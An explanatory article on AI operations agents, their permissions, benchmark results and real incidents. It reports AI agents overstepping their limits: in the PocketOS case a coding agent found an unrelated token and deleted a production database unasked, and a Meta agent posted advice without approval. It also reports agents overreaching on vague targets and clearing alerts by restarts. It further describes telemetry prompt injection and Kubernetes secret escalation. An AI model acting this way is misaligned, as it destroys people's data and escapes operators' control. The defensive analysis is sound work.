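# AI agents in IT operations: limits on secret access, production restarts and credential rotation

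## What operations agents do and what access they need

An operations agent is an AI system that reads monitoring data from running services and suggests or carries out fixes. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), two of the largest cloud providers, each released one for general use in March 2026. Both sell them mainly as help for on-call engineers, who take turns being available day and night to respond when a website or internal system breaks.

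When an on-call engineer gets an alert, they find out what went wrong and fix it. An AI agent can do some or all of this work, and each part requires some access to the company's systems. Read access is enough to diagnose a fault, but to fix it the agent needs permission to change live systems, which also means it could take them down.

### An incident at three in the morning

A hypothetical online shop runs its checkout service in production, the live systems that customers use. It also has a staging environment, a copy of production where engineers test changes first. The checkout service holds 50 open database connections, and each request uses one for a fifth of a second, so the service can handle about 250 requests a second.

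At 02:58 a scheduled release goes out with a typing error that limits the service to 5 connections instead of 50. Capacity drops to 25 requests a second while 30 are arriving, so the queue grows by 5 requests every second. After a minute, 300 requests are waiting and a new one is delayed by 12 seconds. The error caused no delays in staging because traffic there never reaches 30 requests a second.

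The shop's monitoring software detects the problem first. It holds the telemetry, the data that running systems emit: metrics (numbers over time, such as response times), logs (lines of text that programs write as they work), traces (the path of one request through several services) and alerts. At 03:00 an alert rule fires, pages the engineer and notifies the agent. AWS (2025) advertised the preview of its DevOps Agent as starting to investigate the moment an alert comes in, "whether at 2 AM or during peak hours". So far the agent needs no permission on the shop's systems because it only has to receive a message. AWS requires a cryptographic signature on external messages that trigger an investigation, which makes it hard for a stranger to start one with a forged alert.

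Next the agent gathers evidence. It queries the past hour's telemetry, lists recent releases, compares current settings with earlier ones, and looks for a runbook, a written procedure for a known kind of fault. For this it needs read access to the telemetry store, the code repository and the control plane. The control plane is the shared machinery that configures other systems, such as routing, deployment, quotas and access rights. Microsoft's *Bring Your Own GitHub App* explains that Azure SRE Agent can reach the code repository through its own service account instead of an employee's personal token.

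An agent's findings depend on the data its team has collected. In a guide on Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog, an engineer describes how an agent with read access examines a Windows web server without logging in to it. The agent uses Azure's control plane and any logs the team sends to a central store. It cannot read a file the team did not collect, or run a live connection test instead.

In the shop's case, traces show requests waiting for a database connection, the database itself is nearly idle, and the release at 02:58 cut the connection pool to 5. Diagnosing the problem from this evidence needs no further permission, since the model is only combining what it has already read. The diagnosis can still be wrong, because database timeout errors would fit an overloaded database just as well, and an agent that had not checked the database's load might recommend restarting it. The Microsoft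 guide includes instructions for the agent to treat correlation as a lead, not proof of a cause, and to check whether the server is still reporting before concluding that it has no errors.

The agent then proposes a rollback, which would return the service to its state before the change. It posts the proposal in the team's chat and opens a ticket. Opening a ticket is already a write action, though a mild one, because it changes the ticket system but not the shop. In June 2026 AWS still listed tickets and support cases as the only things its agent's tools could create or change.

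To carry out the rollback on Amazon's container service, the agent needs the `ecs:UpdateService` permission, which lets it point checkout back to the previous release. The platform then starts new copies of the service and shuts down the faulty ones. On AWS, the agent's execution pauses until a person approves or rejects the rollback, according to AWS's *ApprovalAction* reference page.

Verification uses the same read permissions as evidence gathering. Once there are 50 connections again, the backlog clears in seconds and response times fall. A careful agent also checks that orders are going through, because response times can also be low when a service is rejecting every request.

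Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tried this sequence on AWS DevOps Agent. In a demonstration environment with a broken network route, the agent investigated, produced a plan, asked for approval and added the missing route, and the application recovered. In a second scenario, Takayama deleted a firewall rule, which cut the application off from its database. The agent's plan included restoring the rule, but the agent could not do so because AWS does not support that operation as an agent action. Both were planted faults from a published demo, so they are better evidence that the process works than of how well the agent would handle a complicated real incident.

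### Identities, roles and limits

Every permission in the walk-through is attached to the agent identity, the account under which the agent acts. Azure creates this identity automatically when a customer sets up Azure SRE Agent, according to Microsoft's *Overview of Azure SRE Agent*. A separate identity lets the company restrict the agent without restricting anyone else, and it lets an investigator see afterwards which actions were the agent's. However, when Azure SRE Agent works inside an AWS account, Microsoft gives it the same session name in the AWS audit log for every investigation, so the name alone identifies the agent but not the incident it was working on.

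Under role-based access, administrators usually assign permissions through roles, which are named sets of permissions such as "Reader", rather than one at a time. AWS DevOps Agent uses a read-only role for investigations. AWS lets only its own agent service assume that role, and only when acting for the customer's own account.

Roles usually follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its task requires. AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent*, a technical guide on the company's community site, describes the product as following a "least-privilege, read-first model". Customers can narrow the role further, and AWS gives sample policies that confine the agent to two regions or to servers with a particular label. Narrowing the role reduces the blast radius, which is the range of systems, users and data that a wrong action can harm. For example, an agent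 that rolls back the wrong service could disrupt payments or the warehouse if its role covers the whole account, but only checkout if its role is limited to checkout.

Convenient setup can lead users to grant an agent more access than it needs. A Microsoft guide to connecting the Azure agent to Atlassian, whose products many teams use for tickets and documentation, includes a link for creating an access token with every available scope preselected. These scopes include administration of code repositories on Atlassian's Bitbucket service, although, according to the guide, Atlassian does not yet list any Bitbucket tools as supported. Users can go back and select fewer scopes, but they have to think to do so.

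That token is a secret, a value that grants access to whoever holds it. Passwords and private keys are secrets too. Some designs avoid them. Microsoft uses federation for its connections to AWS and Google Cloud, in which one cloud confirms the agent's identity to the other, so there is no long-lived key to store or leak.

An attacker may also use prompt injection, which means placing text in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. Operations agents are exposed to this because the logs they read are full of text from outside. The Microsoft guide to web servers, for example, recommends logging the line that identifies each visitor's browser, and a visitor can set that line to anything, including an instruction to an AI agent. AWS lists logs and resource labels among the sources its agent reads in normal operation and asks customers to make sure those sources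 are trustworthy, which is hard to do for the logs of a public website.

The Microsoft guide also supplies an instruction for the agent to treat log content as data. It states that such instructions only steer behaviour and that permissions are what actually limit the agent. An agent deceived by text planted in a log can still do only what its role allows.

### Reading, changing and deleting

Permissions carry different risks depending on whether they let the agent read, change or delete.

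Reading data does not change the system, so the risk is disclosure. Logs often contain customers' personal data, and AWS warns that its agent does not filter this data out of its summaries. Once a summary is in a busy chat channel, deleting it does not undo the disclosure to people who have already read it.

A change alters something that still exists afterwards, such as a memory limit, a network route or the number of servers. A wrong change can hurt customers within seconds, but operators can usually restore the earlier value if somebody recorded it. Deletion may destroy the earlier state as well as the resource, and recovery then depends on a working backup. Takayama reports that AWS DevOps Agent will not delete resources even when its role permits it and the operator has approved, because AWS thinks people should delete resources themselves, with their own credentials.

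The names of permissions match these distinctions only roughly. The first version of AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), the ready-made policy for the agent's approved changes, contained ten operations. None had "delete" in its name, but at least two can be used to delete resources unless another control prevents it. One updates a group of servers and can set the number of servers to zero. Another updates a "stack", a set of resources described by a template, and if the new template leaves out a database, AWS removes the database by default.

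An agent may also need a write tool for a task that changes nothing. In a Microsoft example that uses the Azure agent to analyse cloud spending, the agent has to fetch billing figures with the tool for write commands because of the technical form of the request. A team that wants this report therefore can't block all write commands and has to rely on the agent's role to stop the others.

### The main products in December 2026

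Azure SRE Agent is named after site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large services running. dchelupati (2026) announced its general availability on 10 March 2026 in *What's new in Azure SRE Agent in the GA release*. The agent can operate any Azure service that an administrator could operate from the command line, including virtual machines, storage, networks and databases. Customers can choose how much it does, from recommending actions to carrying them out within set limits.

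At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft gave the agent an identity in Entra, the company's directory of users and accounts, and let it join Teams chats with human colleagues. It also began previewing connections to AWS and Google Cloud. Another preview gives the agent much narrower access. A developer can start a temporary session from a single application's page, and the agent works under the developer's identity, asks before it reads anything, and cannot change resources.

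AWS DevOps Agent went into preview in December 2025 and became generally available on 31 March 2026. AWS (2026) wrote that by then it could also investigate applications in Azure and in customers' own data centres. At first, the agent investigated and advised. On 25 August AWS added the ability to change resources, which customers have to switch on, and every change requires approval. A few days earlier, AWS had widened the ready-made policy from ten named operations to nearly everything outside nine families of identity, account and access services. The policy sets an upper limit on access, which is then narrowed for each approved action.

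The new feature significantly changed the agent's design. In June, AWS had listed the agent's inability to alter resources first among its safeguards against prompt injection. Customers who turn the feature on must instead rely on approval and a fixed list of supported operations for that protection.

In December 2026, AWS announced AWS Ops Agent, the successor to DevOps Agent, at its re:Invent conference. According to an automated MarketBeat news alert about the keynote, Ops Agent is generally available and can review changes before they reach production, investigate problems and resolve them, while networking and financial operations are still in preview. The permissions described above come from the DevOps Agent documentation, and those of Ops Agent may differ. AWS also introduced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials, according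 to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*.

The names can be confusing. Google Cloud's "Ops Agent", which has existed for years, is a program that collects logs and metrics from servers, not an AI system. Google Cloud's *Transition to the Generally Available version of the Ops Agent* describes it as the replacement for the company's older logging and monitoring programs.

Companies other than cloud providers also sell operations agents. One is PagerDuty, whose main business is alerting on-call engineers. Its *SRE Agent in MS Teams now available for Early Access* (2026) describes an SRE Agent that diagnoses incidents, recommends remediation (an action meant to end or reduce an incident) and writes playbooks from past cases.

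### Coding agents that hold cloud credentials

Coding agents write and edit software, usually in a developer's terminal, where they can run commands as the developer. If the developer has logged in to a cloud account from that terminal, the agent can often use the login too, so it can reach production without anyone deciding to grant it access or an administrator defining a role for it. Many of the recorded incidents in which AI agents damaged live systems involved coding agents with this kind of access rather than dedicated operations products.

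AWS DevOps Agent is easy to confuse with Kiro, a coding agent that AWS sells separately but names alongside it in material on software delivery. When DevOps Agent became generally available, InfoQ (2026) quoted a Reddit user who asked whether it was "the same one that dropped a production environment last month". The article does not identify the outage.

Coding agents and operations agents overlap in practice. AWS promotes the command-line version of Kiro, its coding agent, for routine cloud administration as well as coding, and that administration is operations work. The two kinds of agent can also be connected. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, shows how to let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, call AWS DevOps Agent. The setup stores an access token, which is a secret, in a text file in the project folder.

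An incident with a coding agent is therefore good evidence of what happens when any AI system, including an operations agent, has access to powerful credentials. It is weaker evidence of how often a dedicated operations product misreads an outage, because a coding agent that wrecks a database usually wasn't handling an outage at the time.

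## How a summary or suggested fix becomes a serious outage

An agent's summary of an incident can take a website down only when a person or the agent acts on it. The agent may misidentify the cause and suggest a fix that disrupts a healthy part of the system. It may identify the cause correctly but apply the fix to the wrong target or too broadly. A person may carry out the agent's bad advice, which limits on the agent's permissions don't prevent. An outsider may also have planted text in the telemetry to mislead the agent.

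### A wrong diagnosis

Suppose the agent in the online shop's incident misreads the timeout errors and recommends restarting the database, which is healthy. The engineer agrees, and the restart takes 40 seconds. During that time checkout, which had been slow but still handling 25 requests a second, handles none. Payments and the warehouse use the same database, so the whole shop goes down. Another 1,200 requests arrive at checkout during the restart. When the database comes back, checkout still has only 5 connections, so the queue keeps growing, and the engineer has to separate the effects of the restart from the original problem.

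How often agents get the cause wrong depends heavily on the test. No model reached 50% on the diagnosis test in *ITBench-AA* (2026), which Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, built with IBM and launched in May. The incidents take place in systems run by Kubernetes, widely used software that starts, stops and restarts programs across many servers. According to the *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page, an agent receives a saved snapshot of each incident, with its alerts, events and traces, and has to name the components responsible.

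In a test of 59 incidents described in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 46.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 45.8%. A model that misses any root cause gets zero for that incident. An engineer might still find a partial answer useful, so the scores somewhat understate how much the models can help. But partial answers can also mislead. In one incident, seven alerts reported high error rates because people had taken servers offline for maintenance. An agent that saw only the errors might roll back a good release.

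Scores on other benchmarks are hard to compare with these. In *ITBench* (Jha and colleagues, 2025), the project the newer test builds on, agents resolved only 11.4% of the operations scenarios. That figure counts incidents resolved rather than causes named, so the gap between it and 46.7% doesn't measure progress. On OpenRCA, another diagnosis benchmark with all-or-nothing scoring, LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 34.9%.

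*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on running systems instead of snapshots. Its 90 problems consist of faults planted in working applications with simulated user traffic. Each agent had to submit a diagnosis and then repair the system. The agents were Stratus, a research agent built for operations, and two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A language model marked the diagnoses against a nine-question checklist, and it agreed with a human expert on 95% of a sample of 100. Software then checked whether the fault was gone and the system healthy.

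Between 38.1% and 72.6% of the diagnoses were correct, depending on the agent, the model and whether the system was noisy. Noise means small disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. Clark and colleagues injected two kinds of noise every five minutes, and every agent they tested got worse at diagnosis. The best score, from Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 72.6% to 62.6%. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault. In several runs they found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were chasing. Large production systems usually have some minor problem at any given time, so the lower scores are probably more realistic.

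The agents failed on some faults almost every time. Clark and colleagues simulated a disk with intermittent read failures. Stratus and Claude Code each ran three times and always attributed the problem to the application's error handling. Neither proposed checking the disk. A team that followed this diagnosis would have changed working code while the disk kept failing.

Another problem involved a retry storm, in which a system stays overloaded after the original trouble has passed. The researchers set requests to time out after 50 milliseconds and allowed 30 retries, then briefly slowed the processors while traffic was heavy. Requests timed out, the application sent them again, and the retries kept the system too busy to answer anything in time. The agents reliably found the bad retry settings, but none connected them with the shortage of processing power, which was also necessary to cause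 the collapse.

Agents still repaired the system in 22% to 62% of cases where their diagnosis was wrong, either because a standard fix happened to work or because they noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else. Without noise, Stratus running Sonnet 4.6 needed an average of 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. Extra attempts matter little in a benchmark that checks the system only after the agent has finished, but in production each one is a write action on a system that customers are using.

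A successful repair is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. Clark and colleagues point out that repeatedly restarting programs "solves" 8 of the 18 repair problems in the original ITBench, because the alert clears while the defect remains. In Clark and colleagues' own tests, the agents Claude Code and Codex used the command group that restarts services for 29% to 40% of their write actions. An engineer who sees an alert clear after a restart may close the incident, and the same fault may return the next night.

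Senja and Razavi (2026) report the most favourable result in *ARGUS*. They connected a commercial language model to a Kubernetes system's monitoring data and had it post its findings in the on-call team's chat channel. The model named the correct cause in all ten staged incidents, but ten is a small sample. An assistant that was right only 74% of the time would still get all ten right about one time in twenty.

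Difficulty probably explains much of the spread. On problems that Clark and colleagues took from older benchmarks, Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.8% of noise-free runs. On 13 problems with new kinds of failure, including hardware faults and retry storms, its rate was 28.2%, and Codex fell from 57.8% to 15.4%. All the models tested date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But a team that tests its agent only on routine faults will get a figure that overstates how well it handles unusual incidents, which are when engineers depend most on outside help.

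*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents for networks and IT operations. It finds that the evidence is comparatively strong for agents that read data and help with diagnosis, but much less complete for agents that change configurations or act on their own.

### The right fix on the wrong target

An agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still change the wrong thing. Suppose the instruction in the shop's runbook is to "roll back the bad release", and checkout has one recent release in staging and another in production. The agent has to work out which one to roll back, and if it chooses wrongly, it may undo a good release that customers were using. In the PocketOS incident of 2026, a coding agent working on a staging task deleted the company's production database.

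The fix can also affect more than intended. Suppose the shop's engineers ask the agent to silence a noisy alert from checkout's staging copy, and the agent writes a rule that silences every alert whose name begins with "checkout". The noisy alert stops, so the task looks finished. But the rule also silences the production alerts, so nobody gets paged the next time checkout fails.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make such mistakes when an instruction leaves something out. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code, rolling back a staging release or silencing a known alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a published software vulnerability or the known behaviour of a tool. Nobody in these tests tries to trick the agent or asks for anything harmful.

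Each family comes in 32 wordings, which makes 2,208 prompts. Ji and colleagues varied the wording along three axes:

- **Intent clarity**, at four levels, is how plainly the user states the action.
- **Target certainty**, at four levels, runs from a full and unique name to a phrase such as "the old one", which could fit several objects.
- **Blast radius**, at two levels, is whether the instruction places the action somewhere contained or on a shared or production system, where a mistake spreads and nobody can undo it.

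Within a family, the system, tools and correct action stay the same, so a difference in behaviour should come from the wording. After each run, software compares the system with its state beforehand. A run counts as a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing else. It counts as an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object, or did something broader or more destructive than the task required.

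Ji and colleagues tested five configurations, all of them coding agents rather than dedicated operations products. They ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex with Codex-5.1-mini, and OpenCode with each of those two models and with DeepSeek-v4. The table gives the results as percentages, and the last column counts only the runs in which the agent acted.

| Agent and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, among runs in which it acted |
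|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 55.8 |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 58.5 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 25.3 | 32.2 | 56.0 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 15.5 | 32.6 | 67.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 55.8 |

The paper's headline figure, that agents overstep in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, therefore applies only to runs in which they acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. A count of completed tasks can also mislead. In the table, DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and would rank first in such a count, but it also overstepped most often, mainly because it acted in nearly every run.

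Vague targets reduced safe successes the most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Agents still acted in 59.5% of the vaguest runs, so out of every 100 such requests, about 5 ended well and 54 ended in an overstep. The agents usually acted on a plausible object instead of asking which one the user meant.

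Vague intent mattered less, though safe successes still fell from 50.9% to 29.4% of acted runs as the user's intention became less clear. If only one object fits the description, an agent can often work out what the user wants done to it, but it can't work out which of five similar databases the user meant, even when the requested action is clear.

The agents hardly reacted to the stakes. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and 64.0% when it described a shared or production one, while outright refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%. Ji and colleagues note that this axis had only two levels, which makes it a weaker test than the other two, but the effect was close to zero for all five configurations. A team therefore shouldn't expect an agent to become careful just because it has been told it is working in production.

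Whether an agent asked for clarification depended on both the model and the program around it. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 38.3% of runs under OpenCode and 44.5% under Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs under Codex but only 10.5% under OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit option. The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but the blast radius made little difference to how often they asked.

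Overreach was most common in the two areas closest to an operations agent's work. Agents exceeded the proper scope in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control, and in 77.2% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. In the other seven areas, the figure ranged from 14.4% to 37.6%. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the control plane, where routing rules, quotas and alert settings often cover many services at once, as with the silenced checkout alerts, while deleting a file affects only that file.

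These rates don't predict how often a real company would have an incident. The agents ran without an approval gate, so nobody had a chance to stop them. Ji and colleagues used real versions of light tools but simulated the heavier services, including Kubernetes. Two of the three models were small, and larger models may guess less. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. Only a quarter of the prompts named the target exactly, and a careful team would do so more often. The 77.2% figure is even less reliable, because the paper's task list has seven families for that area but its limitations section mentions only three.

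The benchmark counts every run in which an agent acts as either a safe success or an overstep, so agents still crossed a boundary in about a third of the runs where the target was named exactly and the agent acted. Operations agents may also face vague targets more often than coding agents do, because an alert describes a symptom and leaves the agent to choose what to change.

### A person who follows bad advice

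An agent that can't change anything can still cause a serious incident if someone with more access trusts it. This happened at Meta in March 2026. According to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (2026), an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

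The employee who had asked the question followed the advice, which let engineers see internal company and user data without authorisation. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) puts the exposure at almost two hours, and ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* at over two. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale. The company said that "no user data was mishandled", and Privacy Guides reports no evidence that anyone took advantage of the access.

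Meta defended itself by saying the agent had only answered a question. A spokesperson said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, because a footer labelled it as such and the employee's own reply showed that they knew. In the fuller statement in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), the spokesperson added that the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing other checks.

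That is true, but the label helped little, since the employee knew the advice came from a machine and followed it anyway. If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer who requested the analysis, that engineer might have spotted the mistake before anyone else saw it. Posting on a forum is a write action, but it looks like one of the least risky, so it is easy to allow without much thought.

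Nik Kairinos, whose company sells an AI safety platform, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output. But according to Privacy Guides, an employee told The Information that other security problems also contributed. The incident exposed data rather than causing an outage, and the agent wasn't a dedicated operations product. The same thing could easily happen with one, though, because an on-call engineer who pastes a suggested command into a terminal runs it with their own permissions, even if the agent's role is read-only.

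People who work with an automated system often accept its output without the checks they would otherwise make, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They may do something because the system wrongly recommended it, or miss a problem because the system didn't mention it. In the shop's case, that would mean restarting the database on the agent's advice, or never looking at the 02:58 release because the agent's summary left it out.

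Both mistakes are easier to make on call. The engineer may have just woken up, customers are waiting, and the agent's summary is fluent and comes with graphs. Even accurate graphs may not support the summary's conclusion. In the shop, a graph of timeouts would look like proof that the database was overloaded. To confirm that, the engineer would have to check the database's load, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to save.

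Engineers have some reason to trust a tool that is usually right. If 19 out of 20 suggestions are correct and each takes five minutes to check, an engineer spends an average of 100 minutes to catch one mistake. After a few weeks of finding nothing wrong, many people will check less carefully, and approval fatigue makes this worse when requests arrive all day.

The Meta incident fits this pattern, but it doesn't show how strong automation bias is, because the engineer might have followed the same advice from a human colleague. To measure the bias, an experiment would have to give engineers identical wrong advice, tell some that it came from a machine and others that it came from a person, and compare how many in each group checked it.

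### Telemetry written to mislead the agent

Attackers can also cause these mistakes deliberately, because some telemetry contains text that outsiders control. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can manipulate telemetry to trick operations agents into compromising the systems they manage. The paper's automated attack worked without prior knowledge of the target. AIOps is an industry name for using AI in IT operations.

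Schneier (2025), in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, calls this an attack on the integrity of an AI system's input. In one of his examples, an agent replaces an installed package with an older, vulnerable version. The attacker doesn't need permission to change the package, because the agent already has it. The change also looks like ordinary remediation, since rolling software back is a common response to errors.

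The planted text can be a false explanation of an error rather than an order. Pasquini and colleagues used such explanations to steer the agent towards a harmful fix. An agent that refuses every order in the log may still be misled by a false explanation.

Human approval may help less when an attacker has planted false log entries than it does against honest mistakes, because an engineer who checks the agent's reasoning will probably open the same logs and find the same false explanation. A source that the attacker can't write to, such as the record of recent releases, would be more useful.

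Pasquini and colleagues also propose a defence, AIOpsShield, which cleans telemetry before the agent reads it. Most telemetry has a fixed structure, such as a time, a service name and an error code, and text from users plays only a small part in diagnosis. AIOpsShield can therefore clean that text without losing much that the agent needs. In their experiments, it reliably blocked telemetry attacks and left the agents' normal performance unchanged.

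The result is promising, though the researchers were testing their own defence. The defence may also work less well for systems in which user text matters. For example, if an order form crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe, a filter that removes the name would hide the cause of the crash from the agent. Attackers who know about the filter may also look for false evidence that passes through it.

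### How small error rates add up

An agent can be right nearly all the time and still cause serious incidents regularly, simply because it makes so many suggestions. Take a large company whose agent makes 2,000 suggestions a month. Suppose that 5% of them are wrong, that engineers accept half of the wrong ones, and that 2% of the accepted mistakes have severe consequences:

2,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 1

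Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's suggestions are right 95% of the time. Each month it makes 100 wrong suggestions, engineers carry out 50 of them, and on average one of those causes a severe incident. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one severe incident is about 64% in any given month and about 95% over three months. The engineers' daily experience gives them little reason to worry, because most suggestions are right and, on average, 49 of the 50 mistakes they accept do no serious harm.

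The company can reduce the total by improving any of the four numbers. If engineers caught three-quarters of the wrong suggestions instead of half, there would be a severe incident every two months. If the agent acted without asking, nobody would catch any, and there would be two a month. But checking 2,000 suggestions thoroughly, at five minutes each, takes about 167 hours a month, roughly one engineer's full working time.

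The 5% error rate could easily be too low. The best model on ITBench-AA failed on 53.3% of incidents, and at that rate the same calculation gives between 10 and 11 severe incidents a month. This is probably too pessimistic for everyday use, because the benchmark uses hard incidents and strict scoring, while many of an agent's 2,000 suggestions would concern familiar faults. A company can get a better figure by comparing its own agent's past suggestions with the causes engineers eventually found.

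Real mistakes also come in clusters. An outdated runbook can lead an agent to repeat a wrong suggestion whenever a certain fault occurs, and an attacker who finds text that misleads the agent can reuse it. The monthly average may then hide a long quiet period followed by several bad incidents in one week.

The share of accepted mistakes that are severe, 2% here, depends largely on what the accepted suggestions can change. A wrong rollback of one service usually does less damage than a wrong change to the routing rules for every service. If ruling out the most dangerous kinds of action cut that share to 0.2%, the company would expect one severe incident every ten months with the same agent and 5% error rate. It would have to handle the excluded cases by hand, which would make some outages last longer.

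## Why agents are kept from reading secrets

Companies commonly withhold passwords and other secrets from agents, including agents that may read all their logs and source code. One reason is that, although reading a secret changes nothing by itself, the agent can then use whatever access the secret grants, so a read-only role that includes secrets can let an agent change or delete data. Another is that a secret the agent has read can end up in summaries, memory and other agents, where nobody will think to look for it. Finally, an agent that reads text from outsiders and can also send data out may be tricked into leaking what it knows.

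### When permission to read becomes permission to change

Kubernetes has a built-in read-only role called "view". It lets people and programs see most objects in a namespace, a named section of a Kubernetes system, but not Secrets, which store passwords and tokens. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, the role excludes Secrets because they can contain the credentials of service accounts, the accounts under which programs run. Anyone who read them could act as any service account in the namespace. The documentation calls this "a form of privilege escalation", which means gaining permissions beyond those an administrator granted.

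Suppose the online shop gives its agent the view role and adds permission to read Secrets. Neither lets the agent change anything under its own identity. But one Secret holds the token of the program that installs new releases, and that program can delete the checkout service. If the agent copies the token and uses it to send a delete request, Kubernetes will check the release program's permissions instead of the agent's. It will delete checkout, and the audit log will record the request under the release program's name.

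Administrators can easily undo this protection by accident. In Kubernetes, no rule can deny something that another rule allows, so an administrator can't grant an agent access to everything and then exclude Secrets. The built-in "edit" role, which a team might choose so that its agent can restart a service, includes access to Secrets. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that permission to "list" Secrets exposes their contents as well as their names.

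An agent may be able to obtain Secrets without permission to read them. According to the Kubernetes documentation, anyone who can start new programs in a namespace can attach that namespace's Secrets to them. An agent could start a small program that prints a password to its log, and then read the log. Withholding secrets therefore works only if the agent's write permissions are narrow too.

An agent that can read Secrets in every namespace may be able to take over the whole system. Aqua Security's *Manage secrets*, a rule for a tool that scans for risky settings, calls such access "akin to cluster-admin in most clusters". Cluster-admin is the role that can do anything, and the Secrets an agent could read usually include at least one token for an account with similar power.

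Stored secrets often also give access to systems outside Kubernetes, such as databases. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) explains that anyone with the connection string for a Prisma Postgres database can read and write all of it, because Prisma doesn't offer read-only credentials. An agent given the string only to count stuck orders could also delete them. Many other databases offer read-only accounts, whose passwords are much less dangerous to share.

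### PocketOS, April 2026

In the PocketOS incident, an agent used a secret that nobody had meant to give it. PocketOS makes booking software for rental businesses, mainly car rental companies, and kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The coding agent ran in a tool called Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

On 24 April 2026, the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an API token to delete the volume, so it searched for one.

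The agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it allowed any operation on Railway's API, including deleting volumes. Railway's API required no confirmation, so the agent deleted the production database with a single command in nine seconds.

The backups that PocketOS knew about were on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The next most recent copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

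When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected. This is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model, since a language model can write a plausible explanation of almost any event. The command and the token are better evidence. The agent needed a token to delete the volume, so it could not have done so if it had been unable to read the file containing the token. The written safety rules PocketOS had given the agent did not prevent the deletion.

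Railway later recovered the data. Its developer relations engineer, Abdelwahab, wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was "back up with all their data". Reports that PocketOS lost three months of bookings describe the situation before the recovery.

Railway also extended soft delete, which keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours so that the user can undo the deletion, from its dashboard to its API. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had lost a volume through the API, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent. *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the change and gave an AI agent's deletion of a production database as the reason.

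The new window protects deleted volumes, but not data erased inside a running database. In another support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had erased data with a database command and asked Railway for the same kind of rescue. The reply was that the two situations were very different. An agent that found a database password instead of a Railway token could erase data this way, and soft delete would not recover it.

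### Who was at fault

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. He argued that Cursor's advertised protections against destructive commands had failed, and that Railway's tokens were all "effectively root", so each could do everything. He also objected that Railway let a single request delete a production database without confirmation, and that it kept backups on the same volume as the data they were supposed to protect.

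Abdelwahab disputed parts of this. Railway offered narrower tokens, including some limited to a single project or environment, but PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. He conceded that the page for creating tokens didn't make the difference obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Crane still has a point, because none of the token types Abdelwahab listed is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. Railway's separate login system for outside apps does have finer permissions.

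They also disagreed about backups. Abdelwahab said that Railway keeps emergency copies at another site, and that the ordinary backups only looked unavailable because the deletion had removed them from view. The recovery supports his claim that usable copies existed. It doesn't fully answer Crane's complaint, because more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

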